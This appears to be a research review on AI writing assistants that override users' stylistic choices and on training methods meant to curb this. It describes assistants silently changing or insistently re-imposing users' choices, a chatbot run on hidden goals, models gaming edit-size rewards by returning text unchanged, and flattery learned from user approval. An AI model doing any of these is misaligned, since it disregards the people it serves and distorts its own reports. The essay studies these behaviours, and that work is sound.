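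Banks counted 19 remarks from 11 people about untruth without intent, such as a hallucination or an error, and 7 remarks about lying or misleading from 5 of those same people. People can evidently call the same output a mistake and a lie within a few minutes.

In another conversation, which is closer to persistent steering, the user wants help structuring a paper and the AI urges chaos and contradiction because "logical consistency is a prison". Of the 28 participants, 25 called the behaviour bad. One participant said that "suggesting an approach is one way, and forcing it is another way". Banks counted 36 mentions of belligerence, which included arguing, insisting and ignoring the user, but only 13 of dysfunction, such as the AI being broken or hacked.

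This suggests that people see a false statement as an error but insistence as deliberate. The evidence is weak, though. The two conversations differed in many ways, both were deliberately absurd, and one researcher did all the coding. Banks also asked whether each behaviour was moral or immoral, which prompts people to think about motives.

Participants often blamed humans as well. Some held the programmer responsible for whatever the AI did, and others blamed the user for a vague prompt or for not walking away. A researcher who asks about "aims" therefore has to ask separately about the assistant's aims and its maker's.

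In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 people chatted for about a month with a companion chatbot called Day. Before each session, one model read the person's entire chat history and wrote a profile and a set of goals, and a second model then held the conversation. In some weeks, Day had instructions to keep digging into a topic even if the person tried to deflect. In others, it had instructions to act bored and change the subject. The participants didn't know about any of this.

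Half of the participants (11) said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mainly because of its constant questions. Day was in fact following goals they hadn't set. But every participant talked to a chatbot with hidden goals, so the study can't show how many would have sensed an agenda if the chatbot had had none.

Participants also saw responsiveness that wasn't there. One believed that Day had learned not to probe too deeply, then found out in the final interview that her version never did. After the researchers revealed the strategies, one participant called Day "the mastermind of our conversation". Another thought the revelation didn't matter, since nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use one. Many kept saying that Day "wanted depth" even after seeing the instructions. Analysts could therefore misread user feedback such as "it wants me to write like this", which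 may be just a convenient way of talking.

In one incident in the study, a participant asked Day to use the word "partner", but it kept saying "boyfriend" and told her that "partner" felt too formal. Yun and colleagues describe this as a failure to adapt that looked like stubbornness. The preference may have come from Day's instructions to talk casually, like a friend. If so, all four readings would be partly right, because Day failed to follow a simple request, gave the researchers' casual style too much weight, found fault with her word, and served an aim its makers had given it.

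### Changes that users don't notice

Users can't interpret a change they haven't noticed, and they may miss many. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, people who revised LLM drafts felt that the results sounded like them, although the results were closer to the model's writing on an automatic measure of style.

By the same measure, each person's revised text was more like other people's revised texts than like that person's own unassisted writing, presumably because the revised texts all kept some of the model's style. People's ratings of how much a text sounded like them rose with the measured similarity, but the correlation was only 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

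The paper offers two explanations. People may look for a few well-known signs of AI writing, such as em dashes and the word "delve", and overlook the rest. Or the measure may pick up features that people don't consider part of their style, in which case they haven't missed anything that matters to them. The measure also compared different kinds of writing, such as one person's wedding vows with the same person's apology letter, so it may have underestimated how well people restored their style.

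Both explanations could be true, and a builder should be careful about acting on the first. Software could highlight the remaining traces of the model's style, but as the paper points out, it would then be telling people what it means to sound like themselves.

The participants started from the model's draft and had made no stylistic choices for it to override. People probably know their own sentences better than a model's, so they may notice more when an assistant edits their own writing. Even so, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that users don't mind an assistant's changes, since they may have missed them or given up, like the designers whose edits an agent reverted.

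### Is it fair to read intent into an edit?

When several companies' models edited hundreds of people's stories, they pushed the prose in the same direction, towards fewer contractions and more commas. An assistant that would make the same change to almost anyone's story hasn't singled out one author as incompetent, which is the interpretation that hurts most. If the ferry paragraph's author pastes in a page by a writer they admire and the assistant "fixes" the fragments there too, the author can stop taking the edits personally.

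The shared direction is also some evidence against a deliberate campaign by any one company, because its rivals would also have to want fewer contractions in people's stories. It's more likely that the companies trained their models on similar text and rewarded similar answers, so the models developed similar stylistic tendencies.

But an accidental taste can still steer people. A user who says "it keeps trying to make me sound like a brochure" is describing a real and stable tendency, whether or not anyone intended it. Some of these choices are deliberate. YouTube meant to sharpen those videos, and Day was designed to keep asking questions. A business that deploys an assistant can also give it a house style in instructions that the user never sees.

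Users can't tell from a single edit which of these is happening, but a few more requests can narrow it down. A malfunction should change or disappear when the user runs the same request again. A misunderstanding should disappear once the user says "change only the spelling". If the same change still appears after both, the assistant has either a strong default taste or an instruction to make the change, and the user can fairly call that steering. Asking the assistant why it made the change is less useful. Claude told the blogger that it should have been open about its limitations, but it then made the edit, so a limitation probably wasn't the reason.

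### An experiment on silent overrides

None of these studies changed something a person had chosen, hid the change, and then asked what the person thought the change meant. A limited search found no experiment that did, though one wouldn't be hard to run.

The participants should be people who write for pleasure. Each submits an unpublished piece of about 300 words that contains a few spelling mistakes, and marks at least eight aesthetic choices in it. The next day they get the piece back from an "assistant" that they have asked to correct the spelling. The researchers assign them at random to one of four groups:

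| Group | Changes besides the spelling | What the assistant's message mentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling only | None | The spelling |
| Silent override | Three marked choices, made more conventional | The spelling |
| Reported override | Three marked choices, made more conventional | The spelling and all three changes |
| Silent glitch | Three obvious accidents, such as a doubled word | The spelling |

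A program picks the three choices at random, a model rewrites them, and a researcher checks the result before the participant sees it. The glitch group shows what people say when a change looks like a malfunction.

The order of the questions matters because asking "Was the assistant trying to impose its taste?" puts the idea into people's heads. Participants first say what changed besides the spelling, if anything, which shows how much they noticed. They then see a comparison with every change marked and answer the open question "How do you think these changes came about?" Two people who don't know which group each answer came from sort the answers into the four readings, and an answer can fit more than one or none.

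Only then do participants rate some statements from 1 to 7, in random order:

- "These changes were an accident."
- "The assistant misunderstood what I asked for."
- "The assistant treated my writing as not good enough."
- "The assistant was trying to make my writing fit its own taste."
- "The company behind the assistant wants writing to sound like this."

Participants could also answer Harari and Amir's questions about self-threat, which would show whether those who feel threatened also tend to believe that the assistant has judged them. Finally, they would choose whether this assistant or an ordinary spell checker corrects their next piece, because that choice is better evidence of trust than another rating.

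The main comparison is the share of people in the silent and reported groups whose open answers mention an aim. To detect a difference between shares p₁ and p₂ 80% of the time, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

If the shares were 20% and 30%, n would be about 290. Those shares are guesses, so the researchers should check them with a small pilot. Unasked help from ChatGPT had an effect of 0.24 on self-threat, and detecting an effect that small in the ratings would take about 270 people per group. Three hundred per group, or 1,200 in all, would be enough for both. About 5% of Harari and Amir's recruits failed attention checks, so the researchers should recruit around 1,265.

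The comparison should include everyone in both groups, not just those who spotted the changes unaided. People who notice a missing fragment are probably more attached to their fragments, and more people will notice when the message points it out. Comparing only those who noticed would therefore confuse the effect of silence with differences in attachment.

If people take silence for concealment, more of the silent group will mention an aim. But the blogger complained about a preference that Claude stated openly, so a message such as "I made three sentences more conventional" might look more like an attempt to impose a taste than a silent change does. An assistant should report its changes in either case, but the second result would mean that reporting an override doesn't make up for it.

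A second round could test persistent steering. Everyone in the two override groups would restore their three choices and ask the assistant for a synonym for one word. For half of them, the assistant would also remake one of the changes they had declined. If insistence makes people see intent, mentions of an aim should rise sharply in that half.

Neither round would test Shull's worry about what the audience would think of him. To test it, the researchers could borrow from *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), which compares how readers see the same writers through their own words and through AI-assisted text that the writers had edited and approved. One group of readers would get each original story with only its spelling corrected, and another would get the version with the three overrides. Both groups would answer the same questions about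 the author, including whether the author had used AI to write the story.

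## Training assistants to leave choices alone

If an assistant keeps overriding users' choices, its developers can change the prompt or the interface, but the tendency comes largely from training, and more training can weaken it.

### Where default taste comes from

Post-training usually has three stages, and a model can acquire aesthetic preferences in any of them. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task many times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

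Post-training seems to have a large effect on stylistic habits such as em dash use. Companies initially train their models on similar text, but the models in Freeburg's tests used em dashes at very different rates, and Llama used none. Freeburg argues that models learn the habit from that text and that post-training determines how strong it is. But companies also select their text differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

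A stranger preference is easier to trace. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four small models, using requests as plain as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "keeper" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and about half had a lighthouse. "Elias" was roughly 900 times as common as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

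One of the four models, OLMo 3, has public training data. Only 3.8% of the stories in its post-training data contained any of the 11 words, but the share rose from 3.0% in the example answers to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the RL data. This fits the idea that the later stages amplify a rare pattern, though Hamilton and Mimno didn't retrain the model without those stories to check. They suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which fill many of the other stories, and towards safe subjects like lighthouse keepers.

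### Raters' liking for familiar text

The people who compare answers may also prefer the ones that sound familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this *typicality bias* and cites older findings in psychology that people tend to like things they have met before and to trust text that is easy to read.

To test for the bias, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset called HelpSteer. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. The researchers then checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. They measured typicality by how probable the answer was according to a base model, which is a model that has learned to predict text but hasn't had post-training. In their formula, the reward for answer y to prompt x is

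r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x) + noise,

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π₀ is the base model's probability and α is the strength of the bias. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. But a typical answer may also be clearer, and correctness ratings wouldn't capture that, so part of α could reflect real quality.

Even a modest bias can have a large effect because of how preference training works. It looks for a model π that earns a high reward without moving too far from the base model, and a number β sets the penalty for moving. The best solution is known to be

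π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β).

Putting the biased reward into this gives

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(x, y) / β).

When two answers are equally good, they differ only in the first factor. Suppose the base model would write "Gulls cried overhead." four times as often as "Gulls.", and raters consider them equally good. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3, so the trained model writes the full sentence 4³ = 64 times as often as the fragment. The fragment falls from one answer in five to one in 65. This especially affects matters of taste, where many answers are about equally good.

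*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are more varied than the text they should match, so a loss of variety isn't inevitable. It also cites evidence that the biggest loss comes from training on example answers in some model families and from preference training in others. By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes research by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety and preference training reduced it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the loss to the penalty for moving away from the base model, which it says makes the trained model overweight majority opinions. That explanation is compatible with typicality bias, since both α and β appear in the exponent.

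Collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't help, because a reward that predicted the raters perfectly would reproduce their bias too.

All of this research is about writing from scratch. When a model edits, it also has the author's draft, which should keep its output closer to the author's wording. The same bias may plausibly also lead a model to turn "Gulls." into a full sentence during editing, but none of these studies tested that.

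### Rewarding small repairs

Computer code is where researchers have trained for small edits most directly. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, they took a small model, Qwen3-4B, and 4,141 Python programs that they had broken in known ways. They compared four methods:

1. **Imitation.** The model learns to reproduce the smallest fix.
2. **Selective imitation.** The model makes eight repairs of each program, and then learns from up to three working ones with the smallest edits.
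3. **Preference training.** From the same eight, the model learns to prefer the working repair with the smallest edit to the one with the largest.
4. **RL.** The model makes 16 repairs of each program, and a formula scores each one.

The RL score for a working repair was 0.1 − E, where E is the excess edit. A repair that failed the tests scored −0.2, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failed one.

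The researchers tested each model on the kinds of errors it had trained on and on 20 unfamiliar kinds. They also measured how well it could still write new programs.

| Training | Repaired, familiar errors | Repaired, unfamiliar errors | Excess edit, unfamiliar errors | Change in general coding score (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| Selective imitation | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 |
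| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| RL | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 |

The model trained by imitation looked nearly perfect until it was tested on unfamiliar kinds of errors. It had learned to reverse particular kinds of damage, not to limit its edits in general. It repaired fewer than half of the unfamiliar errors, and its very small amount of unnecessary editing was measured only on those successful repairs. Among the methods that coped with unfamiliar errors, reinforcement learning produced by far the smallest edits, and it didn't harm the model's general coding ability.

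Rewarding only working repairs wasn't enough, since RL with no penalty for edit size produced an excess of 0.189. The researchers got nearly the full benefit by training a small add-on to the model and leaving its original weights unchanged. They take this as a sign that making small edits is a preference a model can acquire rather than a new skill.

The preference carried over to real bugs in Java, which wasn't part of this training. Qwen3-4B's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, although the model repaired only about 7% of those bugs both before and after training.

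For prose, developers could easily make similar training data by adding misspellings to finished stories and rewarding the model for restoring the originals. This would also reward the model for keeping any sentence fragments in the stories. But the imitation result suggests that a model could learn to leave fragments alone when correcting spelling and still "fix" them when asked to proofread.

### When doing nothing wins

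The penalty for excess edits needs careful setting. Take a simple reward for the spelling request:

reward = share of errors fixed − w × excess edit

The builder chooses the weight w. The assistant that corrected all three misspellings in the ferry paragraph and changed 14 other words had an excess edit of 0.14. An assistant that returns the paragraph untouched fixes nothing and has an excess edit of 0, so it scores 0 whatever the value of w.

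| Edit | w = 1 | w = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three misspellings corrected, nothing else changed | 1 | 1 |
| Three misspellings corrected, 14 other words changed | 1 − 0.14 = 0.86 | 1 − 1.12 = −0.12 |
| Nothing changed | 0 | 0 |

At a weight of 1, the untidy edit scores almost as well as the perfect one, so the model gains little by improving. At a weight of 8, the untidy edit scores worse than doing nothing. The two score the same at a weight of 1/0.14, or about 7.1.

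The perfect edit still scores highest at either weight, but RL can only reinforce outputs the model produces. Suppose that, with w at 8, the model makes 16 attempts. Fifteen have an excess of about 0.14, and one returns the text unchanged. The unchanged text scores best, so training makes that output more likely. After enough rounds, the model may stop making real corrections altogether.

A high weight can also make a model skip corrections. When w is 8, a model scores 0.67 for fixing two of the three misspellings with no excess, but 0.60 for fixing all three with an excess of 0.05.

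*CoCoEdit* trained an image editor with a reward that gave equal weight to carrying out the request and to keeping the rest of the picture the same. The edit scores collapsed, and eventually the model returned pictures with no edit at all. The similarity score responded to much smaller changes than the edit score did, so the model could gain reward most easily by changing less.

The simplest remedy is a lower weight. The code study's reward is equivalent to the one above with a weight of about 3.3. Adding 0.2 to every score and dividing by 0.3 gives 1 − E/0.3 for a working repair and 0 for a failure. At that weight, the untidy ferry edit would score 0.53. A builder could also start with a low weight and raise it as the model's edits get smaller.

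Another remedy is to make sure that preservation can't earn anything by itself. For example, the builder could use

reward = share of errors fixed / (1 + w × excess edit).

With w at 8, the untidy edit scores 0.47 (1/2.12), the perfect edit still scores 1, and doing nothing scores 0. An edit that fixes the errors now always beats doing nothing, however much else it changes. That ranking would be wrong for a poet who would rather keep three misspellings than have the rest of the poem rewritten, so the builder still has to decide how much damage to accept in exchange for a correction.

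Neither formula knows which changes matter to the author, so training for taste would also need a penalty for overriding marked choices.

### Separate terms inside and outside the edit

*CoCoEdit* uses a more elaborate remedy. Its training set has 40,000 requests for local edits, such as replacing an object, each with a mask showing where the picture should change. The masks extend a little beyond the object to leave room for a new shape. Training repeats three steps:

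1. The model makes 12 versions of the requested edit.
2. A vision-language model scores each version for how well it carries out the request and how good it looks. A program scores how closely the pixels outside the mask match the original. The first score has a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2.
3. Training moves the model towards the versions with high rewards and away from those with low ones, with an extra penalty for each group.

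For high-reward versions, the extra penalty is

max(0, D_out − τ₁),

where D_out is the amount of change outside the mask and τ₁ is a tolerance. Small changes cost nothing, and larger ones cost more the further they exceed the tolerance. For low-reward versions, the penalty is

max(0, τ₂ − D_in),

where D_in is the change inside the mask. It applies when the model has changed too little in the place where the user wanted a change. A model that returns the picture untouched avoids the first penalty but not the second.

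The researchers compared this with Edit-R1, an earlier RL method whose reward has no term for preserving pixels. These are the results on one of their two tests, where a higher PSNR means less change outside the mask:

| Editor | Edit score (out of 10) | PSNR outside the mask (dB) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 7.56 | 19.5 |
| with Edit-R1 | 7.75 | 18.4 |
| with CoCoEdit | 7.75 | 22.3 |
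| FLUX.1 Kontext | 6.29 | 24.2 |
| with Edit-R1 | 7.11 | 19.0 |
| with CoCoEdit | 6.94 | 25.3 |

Post-training can cause assistants to override users' choices. Edit-R1, for example, made both editors better at carrying out requests but worse at leaving the rest of the image alone. CoCoEdit improved both editors on both measures, and people who ranked the results put it first on average. It doesn't require a mask from the user after training.

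Imitation did worse here too. Training Qwen-Image-Edit on finished example edits raised PSNR slightly, to 20.3 dB, but lowered the edit score to 7.22. The comparison is slightly biased against imitation, because the researchers didn't choose the examples for the quality of the finished pictures.

The method protects pixels whether or not anyone cares about them. It would discourage an editor from making a muted poster's colours slightly richer while changing the date, but it can't distinguish a palette the designer chose carefully from an accidental smudge.

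### Rewarding edits that look human

Prose has no mask to mark which parts may change, but a reward can still be calculated for each edit separately. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) trains a small Llama model to suggest changes to rude, overheated or unclear arguments from online debates. Each suggestion replaces one span of text, and the writer can accept or refuse it independently of the others.

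A suggestion passes only if it meets three conditions. The sentence must stay close to its old meaning, it must remain fluent, and the pattern of kept, deleted and added words must resemble the way people edit. The reward is

R = a × (appropriateness of the edited argument) + (1 − a) × (share of suggestions that pass),

where a sets the balance. The program applies only the passing suggestions before it scores the argument's appropriateness, and that part of the reward is zero if none passes. A model therefore can't earn it by leaving the argument alone.

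The share of suggestions that passed rose from 54% to 67% after training. When the researchers rewarded only appropriateness, the share fell to 32%. Like Edit-R1, the version trained this way learned to do the task without preserving what surrounded it.

They then fed the trained model's output back to it for 11 rounds. More arguments became appropriate, but the text moved steadily away from the original and towards what they called "a generic state of appropriateness". Yet when hired readers compared four versions of each argument for overall quality, they ranked the 11-round version first 82% of the time and the one-round version first 9% of the time.

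Those readers hadn't written the arguments, so they lost nothing when a distinctive phrase disappeared. A company that trained an editing assistant on ratings like theirs would be rewarding this drift. Ratings should come from the authors, or at least from people who have the original and know what the author asked for.

The method has another weakness for creative work. Its model of human editing is based on Wikipedia, Wikinews and scientific papers, where editors would usually remove a one-word sentence.

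### Learning from users' own corrections

Authors already give feedback whenever they correct an assistant. A system called CIPHER, which Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built to use it, works like this:

1. The user asks for a summary or an email.
2. The system finds the most similar past requests and the preferences it inferred from them, such as "bullet points, brief".
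3. It combines those preferences into one description and adds it to the prompt.
4. The user edits the result.
5. If the edit is more than minimal, the model writes a new description of the preference that would explain it.

CIPHER doesn't change the model's weights, and the user can read and correct its descriptions of their preferences. Over 200 requests, its best versions reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Matching preferences to similar requests was essential. When the system inferred a single preference from the first few edits and applied it everywhere, summaries needed more editing than with no learning.

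But GPT-4 played the user, applying a list of preferences. In a small check, three people edited 20 outputs, but they too followed preferences the researchers had given them rather than their own. When Gröner and Chiou tried simplified versions with people making their own edits, the results were much less encouraging.

A successor, *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, changes the model itself and points out that one correction can serve as three kinds of training material. Suppose the assistant writes "Gulls cried overhead." and the user changes it to "Gulls." The user's version is an example to imitate. The two versions together form a preference for "Gulls." The number of words changed is a score that the model could learn to lower.

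For the preference, the researchers used direct preference optimization, which minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] ).

Here y′ is the user's version, y is the assistant's, π₀ is the model before this training, β controls the strength of the training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than π₀ to write the user's version and less likely to write the assistant's.

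The researchers trained models on 10,000 to 20,000 corrections by a simulated user, then measured how much editing the new output needed, as a proportion of its length. For summaries, that was 0.95 before training, 0.54 after imitation, 1.08 after preference training and 0.21 after training on both losses together. The preference-trained models tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of space, which may explain their poor score. For emails, preference training alone did best, at 0.34, down from 0.51 before training. The researchers didn't try the cost method, which they found hard to implement.

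They also simulated a user who fixes only some of what they dislike each time. Imitating the edited summaries barely helped, because they were still far from what the user wanted. Combining the two losses reduced the editing from 0.94 to 0.36. Real users probably also tend to fix only some of what they dislike, which is a reason not to treat a corrected text as exactly what they want.

Real users may also correct very little. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, writers were free to edit an AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Their edits were so much rarer and smaller than expected that the researchers had to change their planned analysis. If a company trained a model by treating every unedited sentence as approved, the model would learn mostly from people who hadn't bothered to edit.

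Cases where an author restores a choice, such as by putting back the deleted fragment "Gulls.", are better training material. The training example should include the author's original draft. Without it, the model might learn to write fragments for everyone instead of keeping the ones already in a draft.

### Fine-tuning on one author's books

A model can also learn a writer's style from published work. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared AI models with writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes at imitating well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The researchers either gave the model instructions and a few examples or fine-tuned it on the author's complete works. Readers then chose between the human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

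The results for readers with MFA training are odds ratios, where a value below 1 favours the human passage and a value above 1 favours the AI's:

| | Faithfulness to the author's style | Writing quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions and examples | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuning on the author's works | 8.16 | 1.87 |

That is a large reversal, especially for style. In an interview in UMSI's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Paramveer Dhillon, a co-author of the study, said that the expert readers had disliked over-explained emotions and stock metaphors in the prompted versions. He suggested that fine-tuning probably reduces these because the model no longer has to guess a voice from a short prompt. Fine-tuning cost about $81 per author.

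The training worked less well for some writers. Dhillon named Tony Tulathimutte as a clear case where the model still struggled with style. Tulathimutte has written fewer books, so there was less to train on, and his transgressive humour, internet slang and sudden changes of tone are hard to copy without making them tamer. Ordinary users could face both problems, since most have written far less than a published novelist, and those with the most unusual styles have the most to lose if an assistant makes their writing blander.

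The study also tested new passages rather than edits. When editing, a model fine-tuned on an author's books might keep the sentence fragments in the next one, or it might "correct" the author's first attempt at something different. For example, if a novelist used quotation marks in six books and left them out of the seventh, a model trained on the first six might put them back.

### Training on written principles

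The methods so far train the model on examples or scores. A developer can also write down a rule and train the model to follow it. Anthropic's "Constitutional AI" (2022) describes a well-known way to do this. The model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it, and the developer trains it on the rewrites. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

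For editing, the principle could be "Change only what the request covers." After correcting the ferry paragraph's spelling, the model would check its edits against this principle and restore the lower-case "t" it had capitalised in the first word. This one sentence covers palettes and line breaks as well as sentence fragments, so nobody has to think of every case in advance.

But the 2022 work was mainly about avoiding harmful answers, and a limited search found no published study that compares a model's edits before and after training on principles like this. The nearest evidence is that models made smaller edits to code when prompted to preserve the original. This suggests that models can follow such a principle when it's in the prompt, but it doesn't show that training would make them follow it without being prompted.

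Letting a model judge the pairs is also risky, because a model that shares the default taste may rate "Gulls cried overhead." as better. It would be safer to have a program list every difference between the draft and the edit, then ask the judge only whether the request covers each one.

The studies differ a good deal in how close they come to taste:

| Method | Material | Who or what judged the results | Bearing on taste |
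| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewarding small repairs (*When Models Edit Too Much*) | Code | Automatic tests and edit size | None directly |
| Separate terms inside and outside the edit (*CoCoEdit*) | Pictures | Pixel measures, a vision-language model and people | Preserves appearance, chosen or not |
| Rewarding human-like edits (Ziegenbein and colleagues) | Online arguments | Automatic classifiers and hired readers | Tone, but not the authors' own choices |
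| Learning from corrections (Gao and colleagues; *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*) | Summaries and emails | Mostly simulated users | Style preferences that researchers invented |
| Fine-tuning on an author (*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*) | Literary prose | Expert and general readers | Imitation of style in new passages |
| Written principles | No editing study found | – | Unknown |

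Fine-tuning a model on an author's work comes closest to training an assistant to leave aesthetic choices alone, but it didn't involve editing. The two methods with the best evidence for restraint were applied to code and images.

### Literal and timid assistants

A model trained to change as little as possible may follow requests too literally. Suppose the writer of the ferry paragraph asks the assistant to make the father a mother. The request names one word, but six pronouns have to change with it. If the reward penalized those pronoun changes, the assistant would learn to write "My mother stood at the rail" and then "No, he said." The smallest change that satisfies the request is seven words, and a builder has to work out that minimum for each training example. Pictures raise the same difficulty, as with the lamp's shadow.

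Some users want bold changes. An author who writes "this is dead on the page, tear it up" will be annoyed if the assistant only adds two commas. RL in the code study didn't make the model worse at writing programs from scratch, which is reassuring. But the study was deliberately limited to local repairs, so it doesn't show whether the model would still carry out a major rewrite on request.

Varying the request is probably the best way to keep a model from simply learning to make small edits. The same paragraph could appear in training with "correct the spelling", "improve the flow" and "rewrite this however you like", each with its own reward. Changing 40 words would score badly for the first request and might be too cautious for the third. The model would then learn to match the size of the edit to the request.

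### Flattery

Training on users' approval can teach an assistant to praise a choice as well as keep it. If users give higher ratings to "I've kept your wonderful fragment" than to "I've kept the fragment, though it may confuse some readers", the assistant will learn to say the first. Developers can reduce this risk by having the user judge whether the edit respected their choices and someone else judge whether the accompanying message is accurate and useful.

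It is less clear how much flattery harms the writing itself. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised drafts after feedback from an AI with one of four personalities. Those with an objective AI added 14.65 words on average, while those with an ordinary, mildly flattering or strongly flattering one added between 6.69 and 8.88. But quality improved a little in every group, with no detectable difference between them. The estimates were uncertain, so flattery may still have a small effect on quality.

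### When the user leaves the choice open

Deference doesn't help a user who asks for a book cover without mentioning colour. An assistant that has learned only to leave users' choices alone will fall back on its default taste and repeat a stock image, such as a lighthouse.

Unoriginal drafts may put some people off more than the chore of fixing an assistant's style. After the experiment in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, 58 of the 81 participants said that, where personal style mattered, they would prefer to revise an AI draft in future, while 20 would rather write alone. Those 20 cared somewhat more about the drafts' lack of originality, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they cared about style and the effort of correcting it. This exploratory result suggests that respecting people's choices won't be enough to win over writers who find the assistant's ideas dull.

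A prompt can recover some variety without any training. *Verbalized Sampling* describes a method of asking for several answers together with their probabilities, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee with their probabilities." A model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical one, but this kind of prompt brings its output closer to the variety it learned before post-training. In creative writing, the output was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with a direct request. The probabilities may not be essential, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that just asking for many answers worked about as well.

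Training can also aim at variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents an RL method that gives the model a set of special markers and trains it to produce a different kind of good answer for each. An assistant with that ability could offer the novelist three distinct covers, such as a muted green one, a stark typographic one and a garish one.

Once the novelist picks the garish cover, the assistant should stop offering varied options and keep the colours as they are. A model therefore needs to learn both to offer variety and to leave choices alone, and to recognise when the user has chosen. None of these studies trained a model to switch from the first behaviour to the second.
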